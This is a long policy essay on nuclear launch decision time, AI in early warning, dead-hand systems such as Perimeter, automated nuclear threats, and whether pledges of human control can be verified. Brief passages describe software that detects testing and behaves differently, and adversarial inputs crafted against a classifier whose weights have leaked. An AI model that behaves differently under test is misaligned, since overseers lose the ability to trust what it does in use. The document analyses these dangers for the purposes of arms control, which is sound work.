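If execution takes five of the 30 minutes, 25 remain for detection, assessment, the conference, the briefing and the president's decision. Giving the president 12 of those minutes leaves 13 for the earlier steps, while giving the president two or three leaves 22 or 23. The estimates therefore probably differ because they allow different amounts of time for the earlier steps. Planners might also want a safety margin. In a 1975 report in the National Security Archive's collection, the research organisation RAND calculated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a president's decision.

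For a missile from a nearby submarine, the same subtraction leaves ten minutes in total. Even the shortest upstream time above, 13 minutes, is longer than that. Unless officers worked much faster, the president could not launch under attack.

Software cannot shorten the time it takes for a missile to come into a radar's view. According to a U.S. Senate document from the Soviet era, in a combined attack the northern radars would detect the land-based missiles several minutes after coastal radars had detected the submarine-launched missiles.

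### Whether the president has to meet the deadline

Officials have argued about launch under attack since the Pentagon adopted it. In 1979 William Odom, a White House military adviser, wanted to cancel the option because warning systems were not good enough and the American missiles would hit "empty Soviet silos". According to a Carter administration critique, a president could decide in a few minutes but "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to ...". Under President Reagan's directive on the subject, the United States would not rely irrevocably on launch on warning, but would deliberately leave Soviet planners uncertain about what it would do.

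*Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study ordered by Congress, gives the most detailed official defence of the option to launch under attack. It recommends keeping the option, which would make a disarming attack riskier for an enemy. It also argues that presidents would very rarely have reason to use it, since the pressure to do so would be high only in a massive strike that seemed likely to succeed. In every other case, enough American weapons would survive for the president to wait.

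Blair replies that the procedure pushes presidents towards launching, whatever the policy is. He calls this "jamming" the president. He quotes General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, who described a system designed to push the president "invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". Blair said in 2018 that exercises still worked this way. In 2019 Chambers and colleagues reported that the scripts for the emergency conference had become more conversational and that training focused less on an all-out attack.

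Chambers and colleagues had access to internal documents and interviewed 33 experts, but few former senior political leaders, who would know best how the pressure felt. The two accounts are also compatible, because a president may be free to refuse during a procedure in which everyone else expects a launch. The Council on Foreign Relations says the readiness to launch promptly has been consistent since the Cold War.

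### Who gets the minutes that AI saves

Supporters of AI in early warning often say that it would give leaders more time. Suppose the steps before the president's decision take 19 minutes, the president has six minutes to decide, and execution takes five. Suppose also that a new AI system cuts three minutes from the assessment. The table shows several possible results.

| Case | Upstream steps | President's decision | Order, launch and margin | Total |
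|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI system | 19 | 6 | 5 | 30 |
| President gets the three minutes | 16 | 9 | 5 | 30 |
| Officers spend them on extra checks | 19 | 6 | 5 | 30 |
| Planners move the deadline forward to protect the missiles | 16 | 6 | 8 | 30 |
| An enemy fields missiles that arrive three minutes sooner | 16 | 6 | 5 | 27 |

Extra checks could help the president as much as extra minutes by making the warning more reliable. An earlier deadline would help only the missiles. The last case is also realistic. Chambers and colleagues expect advanced cruise missiles and fast manoeuvring weapons to reduce the time available, because the present warning system may detect them late.

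How the AI system saves the time also matters. It might match satellite and radar tracks faster than officers can, which would do little harm if the officers could still see both. Or commanders might trust its reading of the satellite data so much that they stopped waiting for the radars. Either would save three minutes, but the second would remove the independent check that makes an alarm believable.

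Blair also points out that to give the president more time, officers have to start the process earlier, when they know less about the threat. He says that as missile launches around the world became more common, officers had notified presidents of ambiguous threats on several occasions. During the Cold War, even the serious false alarms did not reach the president. A president with nine minutes might therefore be deciding about a threat that officers would have dismissed after three more minutes of tracking.

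Every case in the table is compatible with the Biden–Xi sentence, which covers who decides but not how long they have. The P3's clause requires human involvement in informing the decision, but it sets no minimum time either. A government could use AI to cut the president's time to decide from six minutes to three and still keep both pledges.

Chambers and colleagues think extra time is useful only if it leads to better decisions, so they also recommend training advisers and improving the information a president sees. In 2019 the conference still relied on voice or video, and the Air Force was leading work on a decision-support tool for the president. Such a tool might help a president understand an attack sooner, but someone would still have to decide whether the president or the planners got the time it saved.

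### Outside pressures on the time available

An adversary's AI can shorten the time a state has to decide, even if that state uses no AI in its own nuclear forces. Kimball warns that a state could use AI to detect and continuously monitor another state's nuclear forces on land, at sea and in the air. A government that believed an enemy was following its submarines might start to see their missiles, like those in silos, as weapons it must use quickly or lose. Kimball lists striking first in a crisis and building more weapons as other likely reactions.

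An attacker would have to track launchers almost perfectly to disarm a large force. Suppose a state has 100 mobile launchers, and its enemy has a 90 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one, independently of the others. About ten would survive on average, and the chance of destroying all 100 would be about 1 in 38,000. If the chance for each launcher rose to 99 per cent, the chance of destroying them all would be 37 per cent. In practice, the chances would not be independent, because a program that learned to recognise one kind of camouflage could find every launcher that used it. A force might therefore become vulnerable quite suddenly.

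Chambers and colleagues concluded in 2019 that Russia could not destroy most American nuclear forces without dramatically better submarine tracking. Kimball cites no case in which AI has provided this. But a government that cannot see its enemy's tracking software may shorten its own deadlines as a precaution, whether or not the software works.

AI also speeds up conventional war. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Kimball quotes, described in 2021 how target data passes from a sensor through a series of people to a weapon, and expected AI to automate some of those steps. This could hurry nuclear decisions that would otherwise be fairly slow. Chambers and colleagues think a president is most likely to face a quick nuclear decision after an enemy's limited nuclear strike in a regional war, when there might be hours or a few days to decide. A worsening military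 situation would shorten that time, and AI could make the situation worsen faster.

Fast conventional attacks may also hit nuclear forces. Kimball says in his September 2026 article that autonomous weapons could attack installations linked to nuclear weapons and provoke nuclear retaliation. He adds that India launched such an attack in its 2025 war with Pakistan, but he does not describe the target or the weapons.

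The dependence of conventional and nuclear forces on the same satellites, sensors or communications, which specialists call entanglement, makes this worse. An enemy might disable a communications network to stop an armoured division, and the victim might mistake this for the first step of a nuclear attack because the same network carried missile warnings. Kimball lists this danger along with the risk that a wrongly configured program for conventional operations could accidentally trigger nuclear use. The Pentagon plans to integrate the two kinds of system further, and in October 2024 General Cotton, then commander of STRATCOM, named better integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities as a potential benefit of AI.

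Chambers and colleagues expect an enemy might damage or destroy some warning sensors during a conventional war. In the example above, officers could easily spend the three minutes AI had saved working out whether a blank screen meant a fault, a conventional attack or preparation for a nuclear one.

### Deciding before the attack

A leader who fears having too little time can decide in advance. The first order to use nuclear weapons already did this to some extent. The American directive of July 1945, quoted in Knight-Boyle's *All the King's Weapons* (2025), named four Japanese cities as possible targets for the first atomic bomb and said that "additional bombs will be delivered on the above targets" as soon as they were ready. The second bombing therefore needed no new order. The secretary of war and the army's chief of staff approved the directive, and Knight-Boyle finds that President Truman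 had little part in it. She thinks this is probably a major reason he took control of nuclear use that August.

According to Blair's article, presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan authorised military commanders in advance to release nuclear weapons, and the United States cut back this practice at the end of the Cold War. The National Security Archive says these commanders would have had to wait for confirmation of an attack.

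**Perimeter.** The Soviet Union added machinery to advance authorisation. Its Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, was meant to guarantee retaliation even if an American strike killed the leadership. Public evidence about it is limited, and the National Security Archive calls Soviet nuclear strategy "largely undocumented". Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, describe how it worked:

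1. Someone activates the system.
2. Radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors monitor Soviet territory for a nuclear explosion.
3. If they register one, the system checks whether it still has a link to the leadership.
4. If the link is dead, the system assumes that the leaders are too, and transfers launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

On this account, Perimeter could launch missiles only if the official in the bunker acted, so Schwartz and Horowitz call it semi-autonomous. They say it may still be active in some form. They don't say whether the official was supposed to weigh the evidence or simply launch. This matters for human control because an official with orders to launch automatically would add very little judgement.

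In its report of May 2026, Russia promised a decisive role for human judgement, with strict oversight by the highest military and political leaders. Under Perimeter, human judgement would be decisive if the official were free to refuse, but those leaders could not oversee the decision, because the system transfers authority only when it has lost contact with them.

**An American dead hand.** In August 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed an automated American system for nuclear retaliation in the online magazine War on the Rocks. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) summarises their reasoning and notes that they have since repeated the proposal. They argued that hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave so little time that a first strike might cripple the command system before the president could respond.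 An automated system would ensure retaliation and so deter the strike.

Authorising retaliation in advance appeals to people worried about hasty decisions. A president who knew that retaliation was certain would have less reason to launch on an ambiguous warning, and could wait to see whether any weapons exploded.

Schwartz and Horowitz report that nearly all scholars, including relative optimists about automation, see substantial risk in removing humans from decisions on nuclear use. An automated system could fail, be hacked, or act too fast for anyone to correct it. Machine learning systems would also lack real training data, as they do in early warning.

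Other measures would address the same problem. Blair would abolish the silo missiles, move the president and possible successors quickly to command centres that could survive an attack, and rely on submarines, which can wait for months. Chambers and colleagues would protect the communications that carry the order. American law already provides a line of successors if the president dies, so a dead hand would add something only if none of them could get an order to the submarines. That is possible, but it is a much narrower problem than a general shortage of time, and it seems a weak reason to risk an automatic launch.

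### Does activation count as human control?

The pledges' wording leaves open whether a leader who switches on an automatic system has made the decision to use nuclear weapons. For example, a leader might activate a fully automatic version of Perimeter during a conventional war. Two days later, enemy missiles hit a nuclear power station, causing a large explosion and a radiation leak. The attack also cuts the cables to the capital. The sensors register shaking, a pressure wave and radiation, the system finds no link to the leadership, and it launches.

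A leader may decide in advance to retaliate against a nuclear attack but leave a machine to determine whether one has happened. If the machine is wrong, the state would retaliate against an attack that never took place. As long as the sensors are right, nobody would notice the machine's role, and the state could plausibly say that the leader had decided everything.

A president, or a military commander with advance authority, can doubt a report of an attack before ordering retaliation. Both still depend on facts that someone else reports, and may retaliate against an attack that never happened, but the automatic system has no stage at which a person can question the report before launch. An off switch does not solve the problem, because the system launches only after it has lost contact with the people who could use the switch.

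It would therefore be reasonable to count advance activation as human control only if a person at the time of launch can judge whether the condition has been met and can refuse. By this standard, the former American practice of authorising commanders in advance counts, and Perimeter counts if the official in the bunker was free to doubt the sensors. A fully automatic system does not count. No state's pledge includes this condition.

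### Why a state might want less human control

Perimeter and the American proposal are defensive. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a state could also use automation to make nuclear threats during its own aggression. Such threats are normally hard to believe when the target also has nuclear weapons, because carrying them out would invite devastating retaliation. Strategists compare this to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can win, because the other driver then knows that the first cannot swerve. Similarly, a leader can hand the launch to a computer program that will follow its instructions even if the result is suicidal. The threat then no longer depends on whether the leader would be willing to carry it out.

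They tested this argument in three preregistered survey experiments in Britain. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030, and President Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Europe if the alliance uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version, Putin keeps control of the decision, while in the other, Russian AI will launch automatically if early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. Respondents in both groups read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

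| Experiment | Respondents | Effect of automation on the perceived chance of Russian nuclear use | Effect on support for defying the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 800 members of the public | 12.3 percentage points higher | Lower; 20% strongly opposed defiance, against 10.9% without automation |
| February 2024 | About 1,060 members of the public | Higher | Lower, but not statistically significant |
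| October 2024 | 117 members of Parliament (MPs) | No significant difference; about 39% in both versions | About 9 percentage points lower |

Schwartz and Horowitz told respondents in the first experiment that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. They dropped that sentence from the later experiments as too strong, since a real system might have an override. In the first experiment, automation also raised the perceived risk of an accidental launch by more than 13 percentage points. It did not make people significantly more willing to increase military spending, so the threat seemed to harm the aggressor less than they had expected. Even so, between 42 and 47 per cent of respondents supported defying Putin.

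The results for MPs are the most relevant to policy and the hardest to explain. Automation made MPs less willing to defy Russia, but it did not make them think a nuclear strike was more likely, which was the expected reason for backing down. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less certain of their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have thought retreat would be easier to justify to voters. Neither explanation has been tested. Each MP also read both versions, so some may have guessed what the researchers were looking for.

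In the scenario, intelligence agencies had confirmed that the system was on. A real aggressor would have to convince its enemies of this, perhaps with a demonstration, and they might still suspect a secret override. The experiments are therefore modest evidence that automated threats would work in a crisis, though they are better evidence that a leader could be tempted to try one.

The temptation to automate the launch decision conflicts directly with a human-control pledge. If a leader can still change their mind, the state keeps its pledge but its threat is less believable. A state that cheats on an arms agreement usually hides it, but one that automated its launch decision to coerce others would have to let them know, or at least make them suspect it. Schwartz and Horowitz note that such a state might prefer deliberate ambiguity, which would create some fear with less political damage.

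Such a state might not even need to renounce its pledge, since it could say that its leader made the decision by activating the system. Schwartz and Horowitz wrote in January 2026 that Russia had made no such pledge. Russia made one in a report that May, but Putin could still claim that activating the system was the "decisive" human judgement.

Few leaders would probably go this far, because they would give up personal control over their country's survival. Schwartz and Horowitz themselves conclude from the MPs' estimates that the incentives to automate are "somewhat limited". The trigger in their scenario was also far more dangerous than Perimeter's. Perimeter required a nuclear explosion and a dead communications link, while the imagined Russian system could be triggered by a conventional aircraft, or by a false detection of one.

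## Whether compliance could be verified

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping a commitment. It requires a definition of what the party promised, an observable sign when the party breaks the promise, access to the place where that sign appears, and detection early enough for others to respond. A state that automated its launch decision to frighten an enemy would want the enemy to know. But if a state secretly let software take over its attack assessment, other governments would have to find out for themselves.

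Missile launchers meet these conditions well. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic forces until it expired in February 2026, defined a launcher and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Satellites can photograph a silo under construction, and construction takes long enough for the other side to react. Kimball wants the five nuclear-weapon states to freeze their launchers at current numbers: fewer than 800 each for the United States and Russia, about 550 for China (counting empty silos), and about 96 for France and Britain together. He expects governments could check the freeze fairly easily from a distance, using their own intelligence.

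Inspectors could measure objects where satellites were not enough. *If you can't trust then verify* describes how Americans spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying every container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors checked what left an American plant in Utah.

If those inspectors moved to a command centre to learn whether an officer or a program decides that an attack is real, they would see an officer at a desk, a screen showing a rating and a button for confirming it. They would see the same things whether the officer studied the radar tracks before pressing the button or pressed it out of habit.

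### Obstacles inside a command centre

Inspectors would not know what counts as a violation, because no government has defined "control", "involvement" or "critical" in its pledge. Two inspectors could watch an officer confirm a machine's rating in four seconds and disagree about whether the state had kept its pledge. A treaty could settle that case by setting a minimum review time, but it would need a similar rule for every other step it covered.

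Software also gives almost no outward sign of what it does. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin notes that satellites could show a country building submarines and silos, whereas AI work goes on indoors. He thinks on-site inspectors would do little better, because they can't tell what a computer is doing without reading the code actually running on it, and a determined state could easily disguise the code's purpose. He concludes that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable".

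Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* suggests tracking how much computing power each country uses to develop military AI, because that use can be measured. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, likewise draws lessons mainly for AI development that relies on thousands of chips. Tracking computing power could reveal that a country is training a very large model, but it would reveal much less about a finished program that rates radar tracks, which might run on a few machines in a building that already holds many.

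A state can also change its code after the inspectors leave. BISI's *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* points out that a software update can alter a weapon system's capabilities without any visible change to the hardware. Changing one setting could be enough to break a human-control pledge. If a nuclear warning system could run with or without human review, like the missile-defence tool that the Defense Innovation Unit wants, a commander could switch modes in a crisis, and an inspection from the month before would no longer show whether human review was in place.

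*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how arms control is affected when the same tool can have both permitted and forbidden uses. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that paper's comparison of missile silos, which stay in one place and look like nothing else, with biotechnology, where the same fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A language model in a command centre resembles the fermenter, because staff could use it both to summarise maintenance reports and to draft strike options. Its presence would not show whether a government was keeping its pledge, especially if governments follow the advice that McGuire gave on ChinaTalk and put AI everywhere except in the decision itself.

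An inspector who learned enough to judge a command system would also learn how to attack it. The inspector would know, for example, which launches the sensors miss, how long officers take to confirm an alarm, and which communication links have no backup.

### How much detection would be enough

Verification need not catch every violation to deter cheating. Suppose a state gains g if it cheats and nobody notices, and loses c if others catch it. If p is the chance of detection, the average payoff from cheating is:

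(1 − p) × g − p × c

Complying brings neither the gain nor the loss, so its value is zero. Cheating has no advantage over complying once p reaches g ÷ (g + c). If the loss from getting caught is ten times the gain from cheating (g = 1, c = 10), the threshold is 1 ÷ 11, or about 9 per cent. The table gives the threshold for other illustrative values.

| Illustrative case | Gain from cheating (g) | Cost if caught (c) | Detection chance needed |
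|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy penalty | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| Penalty equal to the gain | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Mild embarrassment | 1 | 0.1 | 91% |
| Crisis in which cheating seems vital | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Cheating brings no benefit | 0 | 10 | 0% |

Detection here means that other governments obtain evidence, recognise it as a violation and find it convincing enough to act on, so even a 9 per cent chance may be hard to achieve. Suppose they have a 30 per cent chance of obtaining evidence, a 50 per cent chance of agreeing that it shows a violation of an undefined term, and a 50 per cent chance of persuading their allies. The combined chance is 7.5 per cent, which is below the 9 per cent needed.

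The assumed penalty is probably too high as well. None of the pledges sets a penalty, so a state caught breaking one would face whatever sanctions, military responses or embarrassment followed. Those would probably be mild if the breach was an officer relying too heavily on a computer's output.

The longer a violation continues, the more likely it is to be detected. Even a 2 per cent chance of detection each year adds up to nearly 10 per cent over five years. But if a state removes the human from its warning system only during a crisis, other states have just a few days to notice, while they are also dealing with the crisis.

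The formula also assumes that no innocent state is accused. Let q be the chance that a state that complies is blamed anyway. The threshold then rises to (g + qc) ÷ (g + c), because complying no longer fully protects the state. With g = 1 and c = 10, a 5 per cent chance of false blame raises the threshold from 9 to 14 per cent, and a 20 per cent chance raises it to 27 per cent. False accusations seem likely here, since a state's innocence would be about as hard to prove as its guilt.

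The last row of the table matters for the narrowest pledges, because no leader seems to want a machine to decide on nuclear use, except perhaps to make a threat more believable. If a state gains nothing by cheating, it will comply even if nobody can check. Cheating is more tempting in the steps before that decision, where AI could save minutes in a warning system or hours of staff work, so g is well above zero there.

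### Why states would not simply open their doors

If 9 per cent is enough, a state could in principle admit inspectors until the chance of detection reached that level. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why states seldom do. In their model, one state may arm and another monitors it. Monitoring must reveal enough to make cheating too risky (the transparency requirement), but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned, by attacking or by arming itself, than keep the deal (the security requirement). A deal with inspections is possible only if some level of access satisfies both requirements.

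They show that without this conflict the two states could always reach a deal, even with imperfect monitoring. A state could remove the fear of cheating by granting more access, so arms control is rare because of what that access would reveal, not just because states fear cheating.

Coe and Vaynman's clearest case is Iraq. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but obstructed the most intrusive inspections. They argue that the government feared the United States would use what the inspectors learned to help overthrow it. The inspections therefore never reassured the world, which contributed to the invasion of 2003. Between the world wars, by contrast, the great powers limited construction of their largest warships, because spies could check those limits without inspections.

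According to Coe and Vaynman, the conflict between inspection and secrecy is worst when the forbidden item is small, quick to deploy, present at many sites and hard to tell from permitted items, and when the sites hold other secrets. They compare a ban on producing the nuclear material for bombs with a ban on turning that material into weapons. Production needs a few large plants, but the weapons could be built on many military bases and the work could look like ordinary explosives testing, so inspectors would have to go nearly everywhere. A pledge about the use of software in nuclear command has all the features of the second ban. American nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) alone includes about 250 systems, and few places hold more valuable secrets.

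Pledges about nuclear command may be even harder to verify than their theory implies. They assume that inspectors who could go anywhere at any time without notice would be certain to detect cheating, because arming, unlike resolve, is not inherently hard to observe. That is reasonable for missiles and poison gas. But how much an officer defers to what a screen shows is much more like resolve, and inspectors with unlimited access might still miss it. A state could therefore reveal all its secrets and reassure no one. Their model also leaves out false accusations, although their own account of Iraq includes a very damaging one.

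A state that wants to prove its nuclear command system is safe must show how the system works, but that knowledge would help an enemy deceive or disable it, making it less safe. The term "transparency paradox" fits this problem. It appears in the title of José Ignacio Salamanca Friedlaender's "Solving the AI-Induced Transparency Paradox in Nuclear Command and Control", which *Arms Control Today* published in December 2025. Kimball cites the article in support of his own proposals.

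Machine learning would make this paradox worse. An inspector might need to see only one threshold to judge a rule-based alarm, but would want the training data and the weights, the numbers that determine the output, to judge a learned classifier. An adversary with the weights could search for a heat signature or radar echo that the classifier misclassifies, and test it in private before using it.

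Daley, writing about limits on training large AI models, describes a possible cycle. A state that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Better analysis makes the cycle worse, because software that finds violations in harmless-looking data can also find secrets in it. Daley proposes designing monitoring so that evidence of compliance can be separated from other information, and so that the inspected state can confirm what the inspectors collected and kept. He calls it conjecture whether this would work for AI training against a determined state. Monitoring a nuclear command centre would be harder, because the evidence of compliance (who looked at what, and for how long) is itself secret.

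### Evidence that a state could offer

The easiest evidence to obtain is published doctrine, a government's official account of how it would use its forces. The UN General Assembly called for this in its resolution of December 2025. A detailed policy could specify which steps people must perform, what they must see and when they may refuse. It would show only what the government was willing to say, but others could compare it with later evidence. If a state promised that an analyst would review every alert, and its defence ministry then asked companies for a warning system that could run without one, the contradiction would be public. A government can defeat this method by writing vaguely, issuing secret instructions or changing the policy without notice. It may also have strategic reasons to be vague, as the United States did under Reagan, when it left Soviet planners uncertain whether it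 would launch under attack.

A nuclear state could provide evidence of its practice by letting foreigners watch a warning drill, much as European states began inviting foreign officers to watch large troop manoeuvres during the Cold War. Observers could see whether officers telephone the radar sites, how long they take, and whether they reject a planted false alarm. A good result would show that the crew on duty could exercise judgement. But the host could choose its best crew and rehearse it, or use a slower procedure than it planned to use in war. An enemy could also learn from a realistic exercise how many minutes the real process takes, which is among the most useful facts for planning an attack.

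In a test demonstration, foreign experts would examine the software rather than the crew. The state could feed a simulated attack into its program and show that the program stops until a person approves the next step. A nuclear precedent is the pair of Joint Verification Experiments that the United States and the Soviet Union held in 1988, in which each measured the yield of a nuclear test on the other's territory. They did this to compare methods of measuring explosions before relying on them in a treaty.

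A software demonstration is easier to fake than an explosion. The demonstration would prove that one copy of the program behaved properly on the inputs the experts tried, but the state could install a different version in its command centre. It could also write a program that detects when it is being tested and behaves differently. Volkswagen did this with diesel cars, whose software reduced emissions when it detected a laboratory test.

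Agreed test procedures would at least make such demonstrations easier to compare. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that some of the standards and testing practices are already public because much of this technology began in commercial companies. An agreement could therefore refer to them more easily than to classified programmes. A public test of how often officers accept bad advice would reveal little about any country's sensors, but it would be weak evidence of how that country's own officers behave.

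### Evidence from inside the system

Kimball proposes that AI used in early warning should remain physically disconnected from nuclear launch authority. Inspectors could check this without reading any code. They would trace the cables from the warning computers, look for radio equipment and confirm that information reaches the launch system only when a person carries it over or types it in. This could prove that no machine connection linked the two systems on the day of the inspection, if the inspectors had found both systems and every link between them.

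Even if inspectors found no connection between the warning program and the nuclear command system, technicians could lay a cable the next day, hide a wireless link or build a second command centre that they never declare. Tamper-evident seals and cameras would help detect a new cable, but no government is likely to let a foreign power leave electronic equipment in its nuclear command system. Tracing the cables would also show an attacker which ones to cut. Even if the systems stayed separate, an officer could defeat the purpose of separation by typing in whatever the warning program recommends, and the seals would not reveal it.

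A state could let inspectors record the cryptographic hash of its warning program without showing them the program itself. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one character in the file changes the hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. If the hash was the same on the inspectors' next visit, they would know that the file had not changed.

Checking a program's hash would not tell inspectors what the program did unless someone they trusted had read it first, and even reading a learned model might not tell them. They also would not know whether the file they checked was the one in use, or whether a second program ran beside it. Every security fix changes the hash, so inspectors would have to either approve each update or accept that a changed hash is not evidence of a violation.

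More advanced cryptography could solve part of this problem. An article in Lawfare describes methods by which one party can run an agreed program on private data and prove to another that it ran the right program on the right data, while revealing only the result. With such a method, a state might prove that its software issued no assessment without first receiving an approval code. It could not prove that a person had sent the code, since another program could send it, or that the person had considered the evidence. It also could not prove that all assessments came from the agreed program, because proof that one computation took place does not show that no others did.

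### Evidence that a state does not offer

Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the other state's permission, including evidence that official inspectors would never see. They might intercept a conversation about a new warning program, recruit one of the program's engineers, or find a contract that specifies how much human review the program allows. Such evidence could prove a violation, but failing to find any would prove very little, because an agency might have looked in the wrong place.

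Iraq illustrates both kinds of mistake. Coe and Vaynman report that before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq hid the extent of its nuclear programme from the United States. In 2002, American intelligence agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons, mostly because they presumed that a country so good at concealment would leave no direct evidence. A government that suspected China of automating its attack assessment could reason the same way, and then no observation would change its mind.

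Gathering intelligence carries its own risks. An agency that publishes its evidence may lose the source. If it breaks into a warning network to see how it works, the owner might mistake the intrusion for the start of an attack, causing the alarm the agency was trying to prevent. Nearly all of the public record is also American, so China can learn much more from it about American practice than the United States can learn about China's.

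Whistleblowers could describe what no document records, such as whether officers on the night shift ever disagree with the program. Inspectors in Iraq discovered some of the country's most important secrets only after Saddam's son-in-law defected because of a family quarrel, but inspectors cannot count on such defections. An insider may also exaggerate or know only one part of the system, and the government can arrest the person or dismiss the story as a lie. The AI that Lin suggests for flagging unreliable personnel could make whistleblowing harder, because a government could use the same monitoring to find people who were about to report a violation.

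### The detargeting pledge of 1994

The closest precedent for an unverifiable promise about the internal settings of nuclear forces is the January 1994 announcement in Moscow by Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin that, by 30 May, their strategic missiles would no longer be aimed at each other's countries. Clinton and the Chinese president, Jiang Zemin, made a similar announcement in 1998.

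Neither agreement provided for inspections. A missile's target is data in a computer, and a missile aimed at Moscow looks the same as one aimed at the ocean. To prove that they had changed the targets, the two sides would have had to give each other access to their guidance and launch-control systems, which would have exposed secrets far more valuable than the target settings. The proof would also have been out of date almost at once, because both countries kept their war plans and crews could restore a target in seconds or minutes.

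The pledge still had some value, whether or not Russia could check compliance. The United States set its silo missiles to targets in the open ocean, so that a missile launched by accident with that setting would fall into the sea. But this benefit depended on the setting staying in place, and commanders would have had the most reason to change it in a crisis, when an accident was most likely.

Human control is harder to verify than detargeting in one respect. An inspector with full access could have read the target coordinates and said whether the state was complying at that moment, but there is no equivalent way to check an officer's judgement. Part of human control, however, changes slowly. A commander can switch off a review step in seconds, but cannot restore it as quickly if the armed forces have dismissed the analysts who did the reviewing. A state that still trains and employs enough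 analysts to assess an attack without the software has at least kept the ability to do so, and foreign intelligence could see signs of this in staffing, schools and budgets. The evidence is weak, because the analysts may have no time to do their work in a crisis, but the state cannot fake it quickly.

### How much uncertainty to accept

People who design verification for AI often borrow from nuclear arms control. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, an essay written with James McKeon, warns them against mixing two models. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that a state's civilian nuclear programmes remain civilian, mainly by looking for the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material. Arms control treaties set up checks between states, on terms the parties negotiate. These checks can be extremely intrusive, as under the treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range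 missiles, or entirely remote, like the sensor network used to detect nuclear tests. A human-control pledge belongs to the second group. The agency's methods would also be hard to apply to it, because they rely on measuring a material, and human judgement can't be measured that way.

Panda and McKeon's first lesson is to avoid worst-case thinking. They acknowledge that this is hard for governments, because the more terrible a technology's consequences, the less able a government feels to dismiss the worst possibility. But a state that insists on ruling out every conceivable violation will never accept an agreement. Panda and McKeon also believe the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political rather than technical.

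The dispute over a nuclear test ban supports them. In early 1963, as Daley recounts, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but governments rather than seismologists chose these numbers, each judging how much doubt it could accept. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the ones that needed inspections. Opponents of a full ban had also stressed that a country might muffle a test by setting off the bomb in a huge underground cavity, which was possible but would have been difficult.

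The record of later agreements is another reason to accept some doubt about compliance. The strongest nuclear verification systems could not have guaranteed detection, but Baker found that they had no known major failures, although some of their weaker predecessors did.

Panda and McKeon are right that verification need not be perfect, but their argument helps less here. In 1963 the two sides at least had a seismic signal to argue about. Nobody has yet shown that violating a pledge of human control produces any signal, and a lower standard does not help if the best available method has almost no chance of detecting a violation. The technical problem therefore has to be solved before the political one.

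Combining weak methods might work better. If four independent methods each had a 3 per cent chance of exposing a violation, the chance that at least one would do so is about 11 per cent, just above the threshold in the example. As with warning sensors, this result depends on the methods being independent, and a state that stages its exercises can also stage its demonstrations and write its doctrine to match. Intelligence and whistleblowers add more to the combined chance than their individual odds would imply, because the inspected state does not control them.

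Panda and McKeon also urge specialists to prepare technical work before politicians are ready for it. Daley gives the example of the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades testing ideas that later became part of the monitoring system for the nuclear test ban treaty. Two decades seems far too long for AI, but Perry World House is more optimistic about timing. It argues that agreements reached now can stay relevant for years because their relevance depends on how fast armed forces adopt AI, not how fast companies improve it, and adoption is slow. That seems particularly plausible for nuclear command, where parts of the American modernisation programme are already late. It is less reassuring about updates to software that a force has already installed.

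### Checking a barrier and checking control

Much of the pessimism about verification concerns human control as a whole. A treaty could also cover a single barrier, such as a ban on any electronic link from a warning program to the equipment that sends launch messages. Such barriers, often called firebreaks, are easier to check because an inspector can establish whether the link exists without judging how well anyone reasons. If monitors had access only to the point where the two systems might meet, they would also learn less about the sensors and war plans.

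Lin's verdict of "fundamentally unverifiable" is convincing for a promise that people will exercise judgement, but too sweeping for a physical barrier. He argues that inspectors would have to read the running code, but they would not need to do that to check that no cable connects two systems. Inspectors still could not be sure that they had seen every command centre, and a state could connect the systems after they left. However, installing and testing a hidden link takes more people and time than changing a setting, and any of those people might reveal it.

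A barrier would prevent a machine from launching weapons by itself, which is roughly what the narrow pledges forbid. Compliance with it would not show that a state had kept the broad pledge of human control, because the earlier steps would remain unchecked. Even if inspectors found no link and a person had to type every launch message by hand, the officer who assessed the attack might have seen only a fused display, and the president might have chosen from a list that a program wrote.

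To check whether officers have real control over nuclear use, inspectors would need to know what the officers saw, how long they had to decide and whether they ever refused. Senators Hart and Goldwater could establish such things about the false alarms of June 1980, but they were investigating their own government, after the event. A foreign inspector would need similar access in peacetime, before an alarm, to a system whose owner expects the inspector's country to be the attacker.

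## What an unverified pledge can still do

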